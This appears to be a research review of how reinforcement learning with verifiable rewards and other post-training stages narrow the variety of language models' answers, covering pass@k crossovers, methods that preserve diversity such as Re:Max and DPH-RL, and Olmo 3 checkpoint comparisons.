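| Step 50 | 0.051 | 0.596 | 0.337 |
| Step 150 | 0.323 | 0.457 | 0.152 |
| Step 275 | 0.285 | 0.385 | 0.111 |

From step 50 to step 275, coverage fell by 67%. In a second series of models, which other developers trained with GRPO, it fell by 43%. But comparing only the first and last rows would show a slight rise in coverage. Before training, fewer than 3% of the model's answers were in a valid format, so coverage could not reflect whatever variety they had. The starting point can therefore determine whether an experiment finds that RLVR narrows a model.

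Coverage fell after step 50 even on problems that the model could still solve. On 58 problems that it solved at both steps, coverage dropped from 0.564 to 0.286.

Zhou and Li then looked at how each solution begins. For the numbers 4, 5, 7 and 9 and the target 24, one opening, or entrance, is "4 ×". They gave the model complete valid solutions and measured the probability it assigned to each token. Between training steps 25 and 275, the tokens up to the first arithmetic sign became about 90 times less likely on average, while later tokens became about 1.3 times less likely.

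In the decisive test, the model was given the opening of a solution, such as "Let me try: 4 *". At step 275, it completed a chosen type of solution 21.2% of the time with this help and 1.8% of the time without it. At step 50, it had succeeded only 11.3% of the time with the same help, so its ability to finish these solutions had improved while its tendency to start them declined. For 28 openings that had disappeared from its 320 free attempts, it succeeded 53% of the time with help.

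After the opening, a Countdown solution needs only another six to ten tokens, so finishing one is fairly easy. Ordinary mathematics problems are a harder test. For these, Zhou and Li gave an RLVR-trained model first calculations that it had used before RLVR training but not after. The trained model reached a correct answer 85% of the time on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, and 71% on the harder MATH-500.

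Asking the trained Countdown model for a different method raised coverage only from 0.111 to 0.125. Mixing the weights of some of its later layers with those from step 50 raised coverage to 0.152 with no loss of accuracy. So users may be unable to get the missing solutions by prompting, even though the model can still carry them out.

One word problem illustrates the loss of variety. Henry means to bake twice as many cookies as last year, bakes 15 too many, drops 5 and has 110 left. Before RLVR, a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters worked backwards from 110 in 10 of its 59 correct answers. After RLVR, it never did so in 64 attempts, and 53 of its answers set up the same equation. Over six mathematics benchmarks, the share of attempts with a distinct sequence of calculations fell from 0.78 to 0.44. Yet pass@64 barely changed, going from 0.754 to 0.760, so a model can lose many of its methods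 and still solve about as many problems.

OLMo-3, an open model that went through supervised fine-tuning and preference tuning before RLVR, lost much less variety than Qwen did. During RLVR, its pass@1 rose from 0.508 to 0.613, while its share of distinct calculation sequences fell only from 0.786 to 0.763. Large gains in accuracy do not always require a large loss of variety, but OLMo-3 differs from the Qwen run in too many ways to tell which difference explains this result.

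### The pass@k crossover

Much of the wider debate is about how many problems a model can solve, rather than how many methods it uses to solve each one. It began with *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which compared models before and after RLVR on mathematics, code and questions about images. The trained models did better with a single attempt at each problem, but with tens or hundreds of attempts the original models caught up and then solved more problems. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, for example, an original model with 32 billion parameters led its trained version by about 9% at 128 attempts.

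An example with ten problems shows how such curves cross. Suppose a model solves each problem with probability 0.05 before training. After training, it solves nine of them with probability 0.9 and never solves the tenth.

| Attempts per problem | 1 | 8 | 16 | 45 | 64 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.05 | 0.34 | 0.56 | 0.90 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| After training | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

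The curves cross at 45 attempts, even though training has made the model eighteen times as reliable on nine of the problems.

Over many attempts, a model can reach the right number by faulty reasoning, so Yue and colleagues read the chains of thought for the GSM8K problems that the models rarely solved. The original model had produced at least one valid chain for 24 of the 25 such problems it answered, and the trained model for 23 of its 25, so lucky guesses do not explain the GSM8K result. Yue and colleagues concluded that RLVR makes a model quicker to find reasoning it could already produce but adds no fundamentally new reasoning.

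*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) reports a finding that fits this view. A small mathematics model failed 29 GSM8K problems when it always chose the most likely next token, but solved them after training. The model could also solve all 29 before this training when the researchers sampled it 64 times on each problem.

It is still unclear how common the crossover is. *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real* (2026) argues that most crossovers reported at the usual limits on answer length rest on too few problems to be statistically secure. The limits can also create a false difference between models, because a model that writes longer chains of thought has more of its answers cut off and marked wrong. With a generous limit and 1,060 new competition problems, the paper confirmed a crossover in two models with 1.5 billion parameters but found none in two with 7 billion.

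### Why training can lose a problem

A model that loses a method also loses the ability to solve any problem that only that method can solve. Suppose algebra solves only eight of ten problems, and trial and error solves only the other two. A model that uses each method half the time has a pass@1 of 0.5 and a pass@64 of almost 1. If training shifts it to algebra 99% of the time, pass@1 rises to 0.79 and pass@64 falls to 0.89.

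Liu (2026) proves a general version of this in *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR*. If each method solves some problem that no other method can, any change in the mix of methods that raises pass@1 must make at least one problem less likely to be solved. This loss is not guaranteed if one method is at least as good as the others on every problem. It also does not arise under exact updates if each question has its own table of answers, as in the simplest theoretical model. The crossover depends on the model sharing its methods across questions.

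Liu goes too far in concluding that reinforcement learning cannot widen what a model can solve and can only trade one kind of success for another. The proof holds each method's success rate fixed, but those rates improved during training in the Countdown experiment. A model that gets better at every method could in principle gain on some problems without losing any.

*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) predicts that the losses will fall mainly on problems the original model rarely solves. If none of the few answers sampled during training is correct, the model may settle on a wrong one before it is ever rewarded for the right one. *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real* likewise found that models became stuck on a wrong answer for a minority of solvable problems, while other problems that had been just as hard became several times easier.

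### Overtraining, and when variety disappears

Chen and colleagues explain the crossover as *overtraining*, meaning continued training on problems that can no longer improve the score of interest. If a model gets one answer right out of eight, its estimated success rate is 1/8, and its estimated pass@256 is

1 − (7/8)^256 = 1 − 0.0000000000000014

When a group of eight answers to a problem includes a correct one, more training on that problem usually can't raise pass@256 much, but it can still make the model's answers less varied. Some room for improvement may remain, because a single success in eight may be luck, and a problem with a true success rate of 1% has a pass@256 of 92%. Judged by pass@256, training is therefore mainly worthwhile on problems with no correct answer in the group.

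One experiment trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 20 passes over a set of about 7,500 problems. Between the fifth pass and the twentieth, average pass@1 on two difficult benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. By the end, 64% of the training weight was on problems that the model already got right at least seven times in eight.

The team also trained separate models on only one level of difficulty. Training on problems with no successes raised pass@256 above the original model's score on difficult benchmarks, while training on easier problems tended to lower it. Ordinary GRPO provides no training signal when every attempt in a group fails, so the team used a different scoring rule that penalises those wrong answers. Penalising common wrong answers moves probability to all other answers, including rare correct ones. The improvement could therefore come from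 more varied attempts as well as from new skill.

Tian and colleagues found that variety falls much earlier. They trained two vision-language models with GRPO, and the embedding distance between ten answers to each test question dropped sharply within the first 20 steps. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, 20 steps would fall in the third pass, when accuracy was still improving, so overtraining in their sense cannot explain such an early drop. But Tian and colleagues' measure also includes wrong answers, so some of the drop may come from losing varied mistakes. In the Countdown run, where the program counted only valid solutions, variety increased until about step 50 and then fell.

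Accuracy can also fall after very long training. Huang, Xu and Li (2026), in *All Work and No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, saw accuracy rise and then drop abruptly with five training recipes and two families of models. They attribute the drop to the loss of distinct strategies. Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Ring-Zero*, traced a similar crash to small numerical differences between the software that generated the answers and the software that updated the model. Correcting for those differences kept training stable. A sudden drop in accuracy is therefore weak evidence of lost variety unless researchers have ruled out such errors.

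### Whether RLVR extends what a model can solve

Some researchers reply to Yue and colleagues that the usual training runs are too short or sample too few answers. The best-known attempt at longer training is ProRL, a 2025 project that started from a distilled reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters. It retained a penalty for drifting from a reference model, but periodically replaced the reference with a newer copy of the model being trained. Its developers argued that RLVR can greatly extend a model's abilities in areas where the original model is weak.

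Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash*, compared ProRL's models with the one they were trained from, using at least 1,024 attempts on nearly every problem. ProRL's second version solved 48 problems that the original did not, but failed on 175 that the original solved. Luck would produce some gains and losses between two identical models, but in roughly equal numbers. In most cases, training had made the model more reliable on problems it could already solve. On a difficult graph-colouring task, ProRL was right 96% of the time on one attempt and the original 12%, but both reached 100% with 2,048 attempts. The exceptions included three puzzle tasks, where ProRL stayed ahead at every number of attempts tested, and a leg-counting task, where it fell behind. On that task, ProRL scored 28% on one attempt and the original 4%, but with 1,024 attempts ProRL reached only 30% and the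 original 40%.

The losses were smaller in larger models. ProRL's second version lost about 7% of the problems that its original model had solved, while two 14-billion-parameter models each lost about 1%. This agrees with the finding of a crossover at 1.5 billion parameters but not at 7 billion. Size may not be the cause, since the models were also trained differently.

*BroRL* (2025) samples more answers per problem. It reports that ProRL's method stopped improving after 3,000 steps, with further training raising the average mathematics score only from 61.69 to 62.02. Raising the number of sampled answers per problem from 16 to 512 restored progress. This fits the sampling argument, because a solution with a probability of 1% is missing from 85% of groups of 16 but from fewer than 1% of groups of 512. However, the reported gains are in average scores, which can rise even if the model solves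 no problems that it couldn't solve before.

Tang and colleagues tracked pass@1024 early in the training of a much larger model, with a trillion parameters. Pass@1024 rose at first and then levelled off, while pass@1 kept climbing. They describe this as a phase of discovery followed by one of sharpening. The early rise could also come from the model learning to format its answers. In the Countdown run, pass@256 rose from 0.228 to 0.596 in 50 steps while the model was learning the format.

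Several of these findings are compatible, because a model can become able to solve 48 problems, lose the ability to solve 175 others and still have a much better average score. But Yue and colleagues' broadest claims conflict with later evidence. They reported that the original models overtook the trained ones on every benchmark and in every model family, but in the test with longer answers, two original 7-billion-parameter models did not overtake their trained versions. They also reported that RLVR did not let models solve new problems, but Wu and colleagues found a few dozen that only the trained model solved, and Chen and colleagues found that models learned during training to solve some problems they had previously failed in all 256 attempts.

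Whether RLVR made those problems solvable depends on what counts as unsolvable. A model with a 0.2% chance of solving a problem will fail 256 times in a row about 60% of the time. For someone with a limited budget, raising that chance to 50% is as good as a new ability, but it doesn't show that training created the solution. The open mathematical problems that AI systems solved in 2026 don't settle the question either, because a finished system's success can't show which training stage supplied the ability. For the small models in these experiments, the evidence supports a narrower claim than Yue and colleagues made. At very large numbers of attempts, models trained with RLVR usually lost more solvable problems than they gained, but they did gain some.

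Supervised fine-tuning did better when the model had many attempts at each problem. Wu and colleagues trained the same 7-billion-parameter model on the same mathematics dataset, once by supervised fine-tuning and once by DAPO, a variant of GRPO. On Minerva, DAPO led by 41% to 36% with one attempt per problem, but supervised fine-tuning led by 67% to 55% with 256. The example solutions used in supervised fine-tuning can show a model methods it would almost never produce by itself.

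### Small models and checkable answers

No one has yet measured how RLVR affects the variety of a very large model's correct answers. Nearly all the before-and-after experiments used models with between half a billion and 32 billion parameters. For the trillion-parameter run, Tang and colleagues reported how many problems the model could solve, but not how many ways it could solve them. ModeBench counted solution modes in large commercial models, but only after training.

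Every task also had answers that a program could check. PantryPlan comes closest to an everyday request, since many sets of ingredients are acceptable. But its checker tests quantities, nutrients and dietary restrictions, so it would accept an unappetizing combination that met those requirements. In ModeBench's main comparison, the test problems came from the same domain as the training problems, so the comparison could not show whether narrowing spreads from mathematics to requests such as birthday ideas.

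## Training experiments that try to keep answers varied

If a model can become accurate only by settling on one way of answering, then training that keeps its answers varied should make it less accurate. Several research groups have built such training methods, mostly to improve results over many attempts, and their experiments also test whether this trade-off exists. Success on a single attempt is the most informative measure, since pass@8 can rise when a model's eight attempts become more varied, even if each attempt is less likely to be correct.

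### Re:Max: rehearsing every solution equally

Under ordinary reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a solution mode that stops appearing rarely comes back. *Preserving Reasoning Diversity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Adaptive Replay* (Li, Galhotra and Cardie, 2026) simulated RLVR with two modes that earned the same reward. In 832 of 900 runs, one mode became too rare to appear even once per group of sampled answers on average. Only 2.6% of those modes recovered within the next 200 updates.

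Re:Max, the remedy that d'Aliberti and colleagues tested on ModeBench, saves a copy of each mode so that the model can keep practising it:

1. The model writes 16 answers to a problem. The checker marks them and identifies the mode of each correct one.
2. The training program saves one example of every mode that is new for that problem, up to 16 modes. Further copies of a known mode change nothing.
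3. The program goes through the problems in a fixed rotation. At each update it takes one problem's saved examples and calculates how probable the model now finds each of them.
4. It adds a term to the training loss that makes those examples more likely, with equal weight for each mode.

For a problem with k saved modes, the added term is

rehearsal loss = −(1/k) Σ (log-probability of the example / its length in tokens)

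Suppose a model has solved 3x + 5 = 26 by algebra 500 times and by trial and error once. Each method has one saved example, so the model practises both equally. In the simple table model of training, rehearsal changes a saved method's logit in proportion to 1/k − p, where k is the number of saved methods (here 2) and p is the method's current probability. If algebra has a probability of 0.95 and trial and error 0.01, the changes are proportional to −0.45 and +0.49. Rehearsal therefore raises a method's logit most when the method has almost disappeared.

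Re:Max adds this term to MaxRL, and Re:Dr adds it to Dr.GRPO. The table shows how much rehearsal changed the results on new ModeBench problems, compared with the same algorithm without it. PCMD is the chance that two correct answers use different modes.

| Model | Re:Dr: pass@8 | Re:Dr: PCMD | Re:Max: pass@8 | Re:Max: PCMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | +0.337 | +0.294 | +0.307 | +0.300 |
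| Falcon3-1B | +0.442 | +0.271 | +0.133 | +0.049 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | +0.279 | +0.134 | +0.154 | +0.088 |

Both measures improved at all three sizes. Rehearsal added about 1% to the total running time in the timed runs. In single runs with a 7-billion-parameter model, Re:Max raised pass@8 by 0.17 to 0.74 in three domains. In PantryPlan, the gain was only 0.02, and the model did worse after training than before, with or without rehearsal.

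Practising any past success helps a model that rarely gets a useful signal, so these gains don't show that variety itself makes a model more accurate. In the Python domain, only 1.5% of the smallest model's groups under Dr.GRPO contained both right and wrong answers, and it learned nothing from the others. Its average pass@8 rose from 0.444 to 0.707 when the program saved only the first mode it found for each problem, and to 0.796 when the program saved all the modes.

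A cleaner test compared two versions of rehearsal, one that weighted saved modes equally and one that weighted them by how often the model produced them. Equal weighting yielded about 0.32 more modes per problem in eight attempts. Pass@8 changed by 0.01, with a 95% interval from −0.12 to +0.14, so the test detected no drop in pass@8 but can't rule out a loss of several points.

d'Aliberti and colleagues also compared Re:Max with eight other RLVR methods on the smallest model. Averaged over the five domains, its PCMD was 0.320 above Dr.GRPO's and its pass@8 was 90% higher. The closest competitor for variety was GAPO, which gives a larger reward to modes that are rare in the current group and gained 0.225. SetPO, which rewards answers for differing in meaning from the rest of their group, gained 0.066. None of the others gained more than 0.02, including the method that Lochab and colleagues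 proposed. But the team did not tune the competing methods for ModeBench, and GAPO did better than Re:Max on PantryPlan.

A strong KL penalty for drifting from the original model sometimes worked better than Re:Dr's rehearsal. On PantryPlan, where the untrained model's answers were already very varied, the penalty gave a PCMD of 0.931 and a pass@8 of 0.825, compared with 0.557 and 0.797 for Re:Dr. On MathIR, the same penalty limited pass@8 to 0.207, while Re:Dr reached 0.816. The penalty can preserve only the variety that the original model had, while rehearsal is limited to the modes that turn up during training.

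### DPH-RL: penalising the loss of old answers

The usual KL penalty also has a weakness that depends on which model's answers it averages over. The standard version, *reverse KL*, averages over the answers that the model gives now. *Forward KL* averages over the answers that the original model gave:

reverse KL = Σ p_new × ln(p_new / p_old)

forward KL = Σ p_old × ln(p_old / p_new)

Suppose the original model used trial and error 40% of the time and the trained model has almost stopped using it. Reverse KL weights the term for trial and error by the trained model's probability, so the term nearly vanishes. Forward KL weights the term by the original 40%, and the logarithm in it grows without limit as the trained model's probability approaches zero, so forward KL heavily penalises a model for dropping a method that the original model often used.

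| Algebra : trial and error | Reverse KL | Forward KL |
|---|---|---|
| 60 : 40 (original model) | 0 | 0 |
| 99 : 1 | 0.46 | 1.18 |
| 99.99 : 0.01 | 0.51 | 3.01 |
| 100 : 0 | 0.51 | infinite |

*The Choice of Divergence* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR 2026, uses this property in a training technique called DPH-RL. Its claim that reverse KL in theory forces a model towards a single solution is too strong for right-or-wrong rewards, because the ideal solution under reverse KL keeps the original 60:40 ratio. A better explanation for the loss of variety is that the reverse penalty for losing a method entirely is small, and that training estimates this penalty from the model's current answers, which rarely include the disappearing method.

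DPH-RL first samples eight answers to each training problem from the original model. Problems that the model solves at least six or seven times in eight form a rehearsal set, and DPH-RL saves the correct answers to them. On the remaining problems, the model trains by ordinary reinforcement learning with no KL penalty. On the rehearsal set, it gets no reward, only a penalty for moving away from the saved answers. With forward KL, this penalty amounts to retraining the model on its own earlier solutions. A second version uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares the original and trained models with their average and stays finite even if the trained model gives a saved answer zero probability.

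The team tested the effect on variety directly, using a model prepared to write database queries in five styles. After GRPO with reverse KL, the model wrote most of its answers in a single style, whereas with forward KL it kept using several.

In the main experiments, the team trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to write queries in SQL, a database language, using the BIRD dataset, then tested it on new BIRD questions and on Spider, a second SQL dataset. "One answer" in the table is the percentage correct when the model always chooses the most likely next token.

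| Training | BIRD, one answer | BIRD, pass@16 | Spider, one answer | Spider, pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.4 | 75.0 | 71.0 | 93.2 |
| GRPO | 58.5 | 67.7 | 73.0 | 80.6 |
| Reverse KL | 60.0 | 71.8 | 71.0 | 80.6 |
| DPH-RL, forward KL | 60.4 | 71.6 | 77.4 | 85.7 |
| DPH-RL, Jensen–Shannon | 62.8 | 72.4 | 76.0 | 84.1 |

Both versions of DPH-RL beat GRPO on single answers and on pass@16, whereas under a strict trade-off a gain on one would mean a loss on the other. But neither version fully recovered the original model's pass@16, and on BIRD, forward KL did no better than reverse KL.

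DPH-RL also takes easy problems out of reinforcement learning, which might help on its own if Chen and colleagues are right about overtraining. The rehearsal seems to matter too, since raising its weight from 0.01 to 0.2 in the Jensen–Shannon version raised single-answer accuracy on BIRD from 59.8% to 62.8% and pass@16 from 68.1% to 72.4%.

The results in mathematics were similar. Averaged over seven benchmarks, with 8 to 64 attempts per problem, GRPO lowered the Llama model's score from 55.1% to 51.8%, while with forward KL it fell only to 54.4%. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, GRPO raised the average from 65.4% to 67.7%, and forward KL raised it to 70.4%. The Llama models trained only on SQL were also tested on mathematics problems. The original model averaged 60.4%, compared with 52.4% after GRPO and 61.0% after DPH-RL with forward KL. Training on one kind of checkable problem can therefore reduce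 success on another kind, and in this case rehearsal prevented the loss.

Stronger protection of variety slightly lowered single-answer accuracy. In one variant, the model rehearsed its saved answers on the entire training set while also learning from rewards on all of it. Its pass@16 on BIRD rose to 76.6%, above the original model's, but its single-answer accuracy was 57.4%, about a point below GRPO's.

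A retest by Li, Galhotra and Cardie on two smaller Qwen models was less favourable to DPH-RL. The method produced more varied equations than GRPO, but its average pass@8 was slightly lower on both models (45.1% against 45.4% at 0.5 billion parameters, and 58.1% against 60.2% at 1.5 billion). Single-attempt accuracy fell slightly in the smaller model and rose slightly in the larger one.

### Adaptive replay, pass@k training and evolution strategies

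Li, Galhotra and Cardie propose a method that samples 128 answers per problem from the original model and saves up to three correct ones that are far apart in embedding distance. During training, it trains the model to reproduce a saved answer only if the current model assigns it a lower probability than the original did, and it does so more strongly the further the probability has fallen. With the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the method averaged 41.2% single-attempt accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 37.9% for GRPO. It also recovered about two-fifths of the variety in equations that GRPO had removed.

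Some methods that reward variety directly did much worse in the same tests. With the smaller model, R1-Zero-Div and DQO produced far more varied answers than the original model, but their single-attempt accuracy was 5.3% and 14.7%, compared with 24.8% for GRPO. The variety scores included wrong answers, so much of the apparent gain may have been a wider range of mistakes. With the larger model, R1-Zero-Div slightly exceeded GRPO's accuracy and kept about as much variety as the original.

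Another approach is to train for pass@k itself. If p is the chance of success on one attempt, the gradient of pass@k is the ordinary gradient of p multiplied by

k(1 − p)^(k−1)

With k = 16, the multiplier is about 13.8 at p = 0.01 and 0.0005 at p = 0.5, so problems that the model already solves half the time have almost no effect on training. MaxRL combines several such objectives, and with groups of 16 its average update is the gradient of pass@1 + pass@2/2 + … + pass@15/15. On AMC23, a set of competition problems, d'Aliberti and colleagues measured a pass@32 of 0.875 before training, 0.767 after Dr.GRPO and 0.850 after a single run of MaxRL.

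Pass@k training does much less to preserve different ways of solving the same problem, because a second method adds no reward if the first already works. On ModeBench, the smallest model's average PCMD was only 0.02 higher with MaxRL than with Dr.GRPO.

Evolution strategies change how the model searches for improvements. In *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning*, Ba, Zheng and colleagues (2026) made copies of a model with random noise added to the weights, scored each copy's answers, and shifted the model's weights towards the noise in the best-scoring copies. After training on school-level word problems, models trained with GRPO scored below the original model on both pass@16 and pass@32 in 15 of 18 comparisons. Evolution strategies raised the average score at 1, 16 and 32 attempts, but their single-attempt gain was smaller than GRPO's. This looks like a trade-off, though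 a milder one than having to choose between accuracy and variety.

### CreativityNeuro: a cost to factual knowledge

The clearest contrary evidence comes from an experiment that increased divergent thinking without any training. In *CreativityNeuro*, Schapiro, Park and colleagues (2026) gave six models with 3 to 14 billion parameters contrasting prompts such as "Surprise me" and "Be precise". They estimated each weight's importance by multiplying its size by the strength of the signal reaching it. They then enlarged the weights that ranked highly for the creative prompts but not for the others.

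This raised the models' scores on a test that asks for ten words that are as unrelated as possible, by up to 14 percentile points relative to human results. In a study with 720 human raters, the altered models suggested uses for everyday objects that were more original and surprising but less useful. The models also lost an average of 3.13 percentage points on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects.

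Schapiro and colleagues then tried to protect factual knowledge by not changing any weight that also ranked highly for MMLU questions. This roughly halved the number of weights they changed. If the two abilities relied on different weights, MMLU accuracy should have recovered, but it fell by a further 0.71 points while the word-test scores rose slightly. They conclude that divergent thinking and factual reasoning are entangled in the weights, but acknowledge this could be an artefact of how they ranked importance.

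The finding does not show that learning to give right answers must reduce variety, because the experiment involved no RLVR, and MMLU relies more on recalled facts than on the long calculations that RLVR usually trains. The experiment also used the settings that gave the best word-test scores, not the best balance between the two abilities. But the finding is consistent with the failures of R1-Zero-Div and DQO on the smallest model, and with DPH-RL's small loss of accuracy under its strongest protection. Moderate protection of existing variety often came with equal or better accuracy, while pushing harder for variety sometimes lowered accuracy.

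### Whether the extra variety is useful

RLVR's narrowing is therefore partly avoidable on checkable tasks. D'Aliberti and colleagues also tested one practical benefit of avoiding it. They took sets of correct answers and then withdrew an option, such as a colour in a graph problem or an ingredient in PantryPlan. With four correct answers, Re:Max raised the chance that at least one still worked by 11 percentage points in graph colouring and 6.6 in PantryPlan, compared with MaxRL. It made almost no difference in Countdown or MathIR. The gains fit Lochab and colleagues' proof about even splits.

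Re:Max is harder to apply to writing, idea generation and advice because it needs a program that can decide whether two correct answers are the same solution. For example, there is no agreed rule for whether a night walk to hear owls and a dawn walk to see herons are the same birthday idea for Priya. d'Aliberti and colleagues suggest that another model could judge this, but they did not try it. They also warn that counting solutions doesn't measure how good the additional ones are.

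Forward KL needs no such rule, so developers could apply it to any prompt. But it would preserve only the starting model's variety, and preference tuning may already have removed much of that.

The experiments with Re:Max, DPH-RL, adaptive replay and evolution strategies all measured success on questions with checkable answers. They don't show whether a model that learned mathematics with one of these methods would also suggest more varied birthday ideas than a model trained with GRPO.

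## Checkpoint comparisons: which training stage reduces variety

A reasoning model usually goes through supervised fine-tuning (SFT), preference tuning and reinforcement learning, and any of these stages could make its answers more alike. Separating their effects requires checkpoints, copies of the model saved after each stage, which most companies do not release. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* was an early attempt, in 2024, to measure the effect of each stage. Later papers disagreed about whether the main cause was SFT, direct preference optimisation (DPO) or the reward stage, but they studied different tasks.

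*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) compared 13 checkpoints on the same 15 tasks, which range from school mathematics to story writing. All the checkpoints are 7-billion-parameter versions of Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. Each checkpoint answered every prompt 16 times at a temperature of 0.6, and the researchers averaged the embedding distance over all pairs of answers. They deleted any chain of thought first, so the results cover only the final answers.

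### Three lines of training from one base model

Apart from the base model, the checkpoints belong to three lines. Think is the reasoning model, Instruct answers directly, and RL-Zero skips the two middle training stages.

| Line | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think | 2.3 million chains of thought with answers, written by the reasoning models QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1 | 200,000 pairs of answers, with thinking on | 105,000 prompts |
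| Instruct | Starts from Think's SFT checkpoint; 2.2 million examples without chains of thought | 260,000 pairs, with thinking off | 172,000 prompts |
| RL-Zero | None | None | Six models, each rewarded in one area |

Two details of the recipe affect how far the results apply elsewhere. According to the developers' report, *Olmo 3* (2025), the preferred answer in most of the preference pairs comes from a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters and the rejected one from a Qwen model with 0.6 billion. These pairs don't reflect anyone's taste, so DPO mainly teaches Olmo to write like the larger model. Instruct's pairs also include some that a GPT model ranked.

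The last stage of Think and Instruct is also only partly RLVR. Programs mark the answers in mathematics, code and instruction-following, but a language model grades the answers to general chat prompts, which make up about 20% of Think's prompts in this stage and 29% of Instruct's. The developers used this mixture because training only on instructions that a program could check raised scores on those instructions but lowered scores on AlpacaEval, a test of chat quality. Adding the other prompts prevented the drop.

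### Most of the loss comes before reinforcement learning

The table gives the change at each stage in percentage points of the base model's diversity, averaged over the 15 tasks.

| Line | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity kept at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

The average distance between two answers fell from 0.32 in the base model to 0.12 in Think and 0.11 in Instruct. The Vendi score fell from about 3.4 to 1.8 effective answers out of 16.

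Think lost nearly all of this variety when it was trained to imitate two other reasoning models. Instruct lost much of its variety during DPO. Reinforcement learning changed the total by no more than five points in either line, and the RL-Zero models, which had only reinforcement learning, stayed close to the base model. If RLVR were the main cause of narrowing, RL-Zero should have lost the most relative to its starting point, since it had the most variety to lose.

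Instruct's first figure is easy to misread because its SFT began from Think's SFT checkpoint, not the base model. In training order, diversity fell by 62 points, rose by 24 during Instruct's own SFT, then fell by 23 and 5 in the next two stages. So a second round of SFT on different examples restored about two-fifths of the diversity the first had removed. Some of the restored diversity could be varied mistakes, since Instruct was less accurate than Think at this point. But Instruct's correct answers also varied more than Think's on all three mathematics tasks.

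Karouzos and colleagues attribute the difference between the Think and Instruct lines to the training data, which they describe as coming from two teachers for Think and several sources for Instruct. They list GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1 as sources for Instruct, but the contrast is less sharp than that because the developers report replacing the completions from the two older models with new ones from GPT-4.1. The data sets also differ in their prompts and in whether they contain chains of thought, and no one trained models that differed only in the number of teachers. The paper's advice to distil from many teachers is plausible, but this comparison doesn't test it.

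Measuring losses in percentage points of the base model's diversity can also understate the effect of late stages, because a model that has already lost 60% has less left to lose. As a share of the diversity remaining before each stage, DPO removed 37% in Instruct and RLVR removed 13%. In Think, DPO removed 11% and RLVR added 12%. RLVR still removes less than DPO in Instruct, but the gap is narrower than in the table.

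The averages also don't show one large loss of variety, on the GSM8K word problems. There, reinforcement learning cut the distance between Instruct's answers from 0.141 to 0.078, and the distance between its correct answers fell just as far. Other researchers found similar narrowing when they trained models on tasks with several correct solutions. The GSM8K result alone does not show whether such narrowing spreads to other kinds of request.

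### Stories and contested questions

Four of the tasks resemble everyday open-ended requests and have no program to check the answers. WritingPrompts consists of requests for short stories, PRISM of questions about values and contested topics, and Alpaca and WildBench of general requests to a chatbot. The table shows the average embedding distance between answers to the same prompt.

| Checkpoint | WritingPrompts | PRISM | Alpaca | WildBench |
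|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.540 | 0.408 | 0.319 | 0.335 |
| Think, after SFT | 0.240 | 0.100 | 0.141 | 0.160 |
| Think, after DPO | 0.205 | 0.089 | 0.118 | 0.154 |
| Think, final | 0.199 | 0.091 | 0.146 | 0.173 |
| Instruct, after SFT | 0.276 | 0.141 | 0.170 | 0.129 |
| Instruct, after DPO | 0.225 | 0.096 | 0.120 | 0.122 |
| Instruct, final | 0.202 | 0.090 | 0.113 | 0.118 |
| RL-Zero, mathematics | 0.543 | 0.393 | 0.309 | 0.313 |
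| RL-Zero, code (longer run) | 0.539 | 0.394 | 0.314 | 0.315 |

Both finished models lost about 63% of their diversity on story prompts, and the Vendi score fell from 6.9 to 2.6. Yet GPT-4.1 mini chose their stories over the base model's more than 97% of the time. The base model is a weak baseline because it was never trained to follow requests and may wander off the subject. Much of the lost variety may therefore have been bad stories. The comparison also doesn't reward variety across a model's stories, because the judge sees only one pair at a time.

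The stories also became more alike in content while their wording became more varied. A measure of distinct word sequences rose from 0.23 to 0.80 in Think. A reader who compared only the wording would have concluded that training made the stories more diverse.

On PRISM, the distance between answers fell by 78% in both Think and Instruct. Karouzos and colleagues also used a classifier that judges whether one text supports or contradicts another. A score of 1 means the answers are neutral towards each other on average, and a higher score means they contradict each other more than they agree. The base model scored 1.09, Think 1.04 and Instruct 0.95. Think's answers still contradicted each other slightly more than they agreed, even though their content was similar. The researchers couldn't tell whether this came from a range of real positions or from inconsistency, a difference that matters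 to someone asking about abortion or immigration.

On these four tasks, SFT reduced diversity the most in both lines. Instruct's average loss of 23 points at DPO came mostly from other tasks, such as summarising news and predicting what a piece of code will output. DPO still had a larger effect on these four tasks than reinforcement learning did. In Instruct, DPO removed 5% to 32% of the remaining diversity on each task, and reinforcement learning removed 3% to 10%. In Think, reinforcement learning left stories and PRISM almost unchanged and made answers to Alpaca and WildBench more varied.

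The mathematics row for RL-Zero is the closest to a direct test of the narrowing theory, because this model's only training after the base stage was RLVR on mathematics. Its answers to story prompts were as varied as the base model's. Its stories were also no better, winning 50% of comparisons with the base model's. On the other three tasks it kept between 93% and 97% of the base model's diversity. The training therefore had little effect on stories or on answers to questions about values.

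### How much RL-Zero can show

RL-Zero may have stayed varied because it learned so little. Its six models answered between 50% and 61% of GSM8K problems correctly on one attempt, against 56% for the base model, 80% for Instruct and 93% for Think. On the algebra problems in MATH, the base model scored 50% and the RL-Zero models 48% to 54%. A run that barely changes a model's accuracy can't be expected to change its variety much, and it is weak evidence about runs that greatly improve a model's math.

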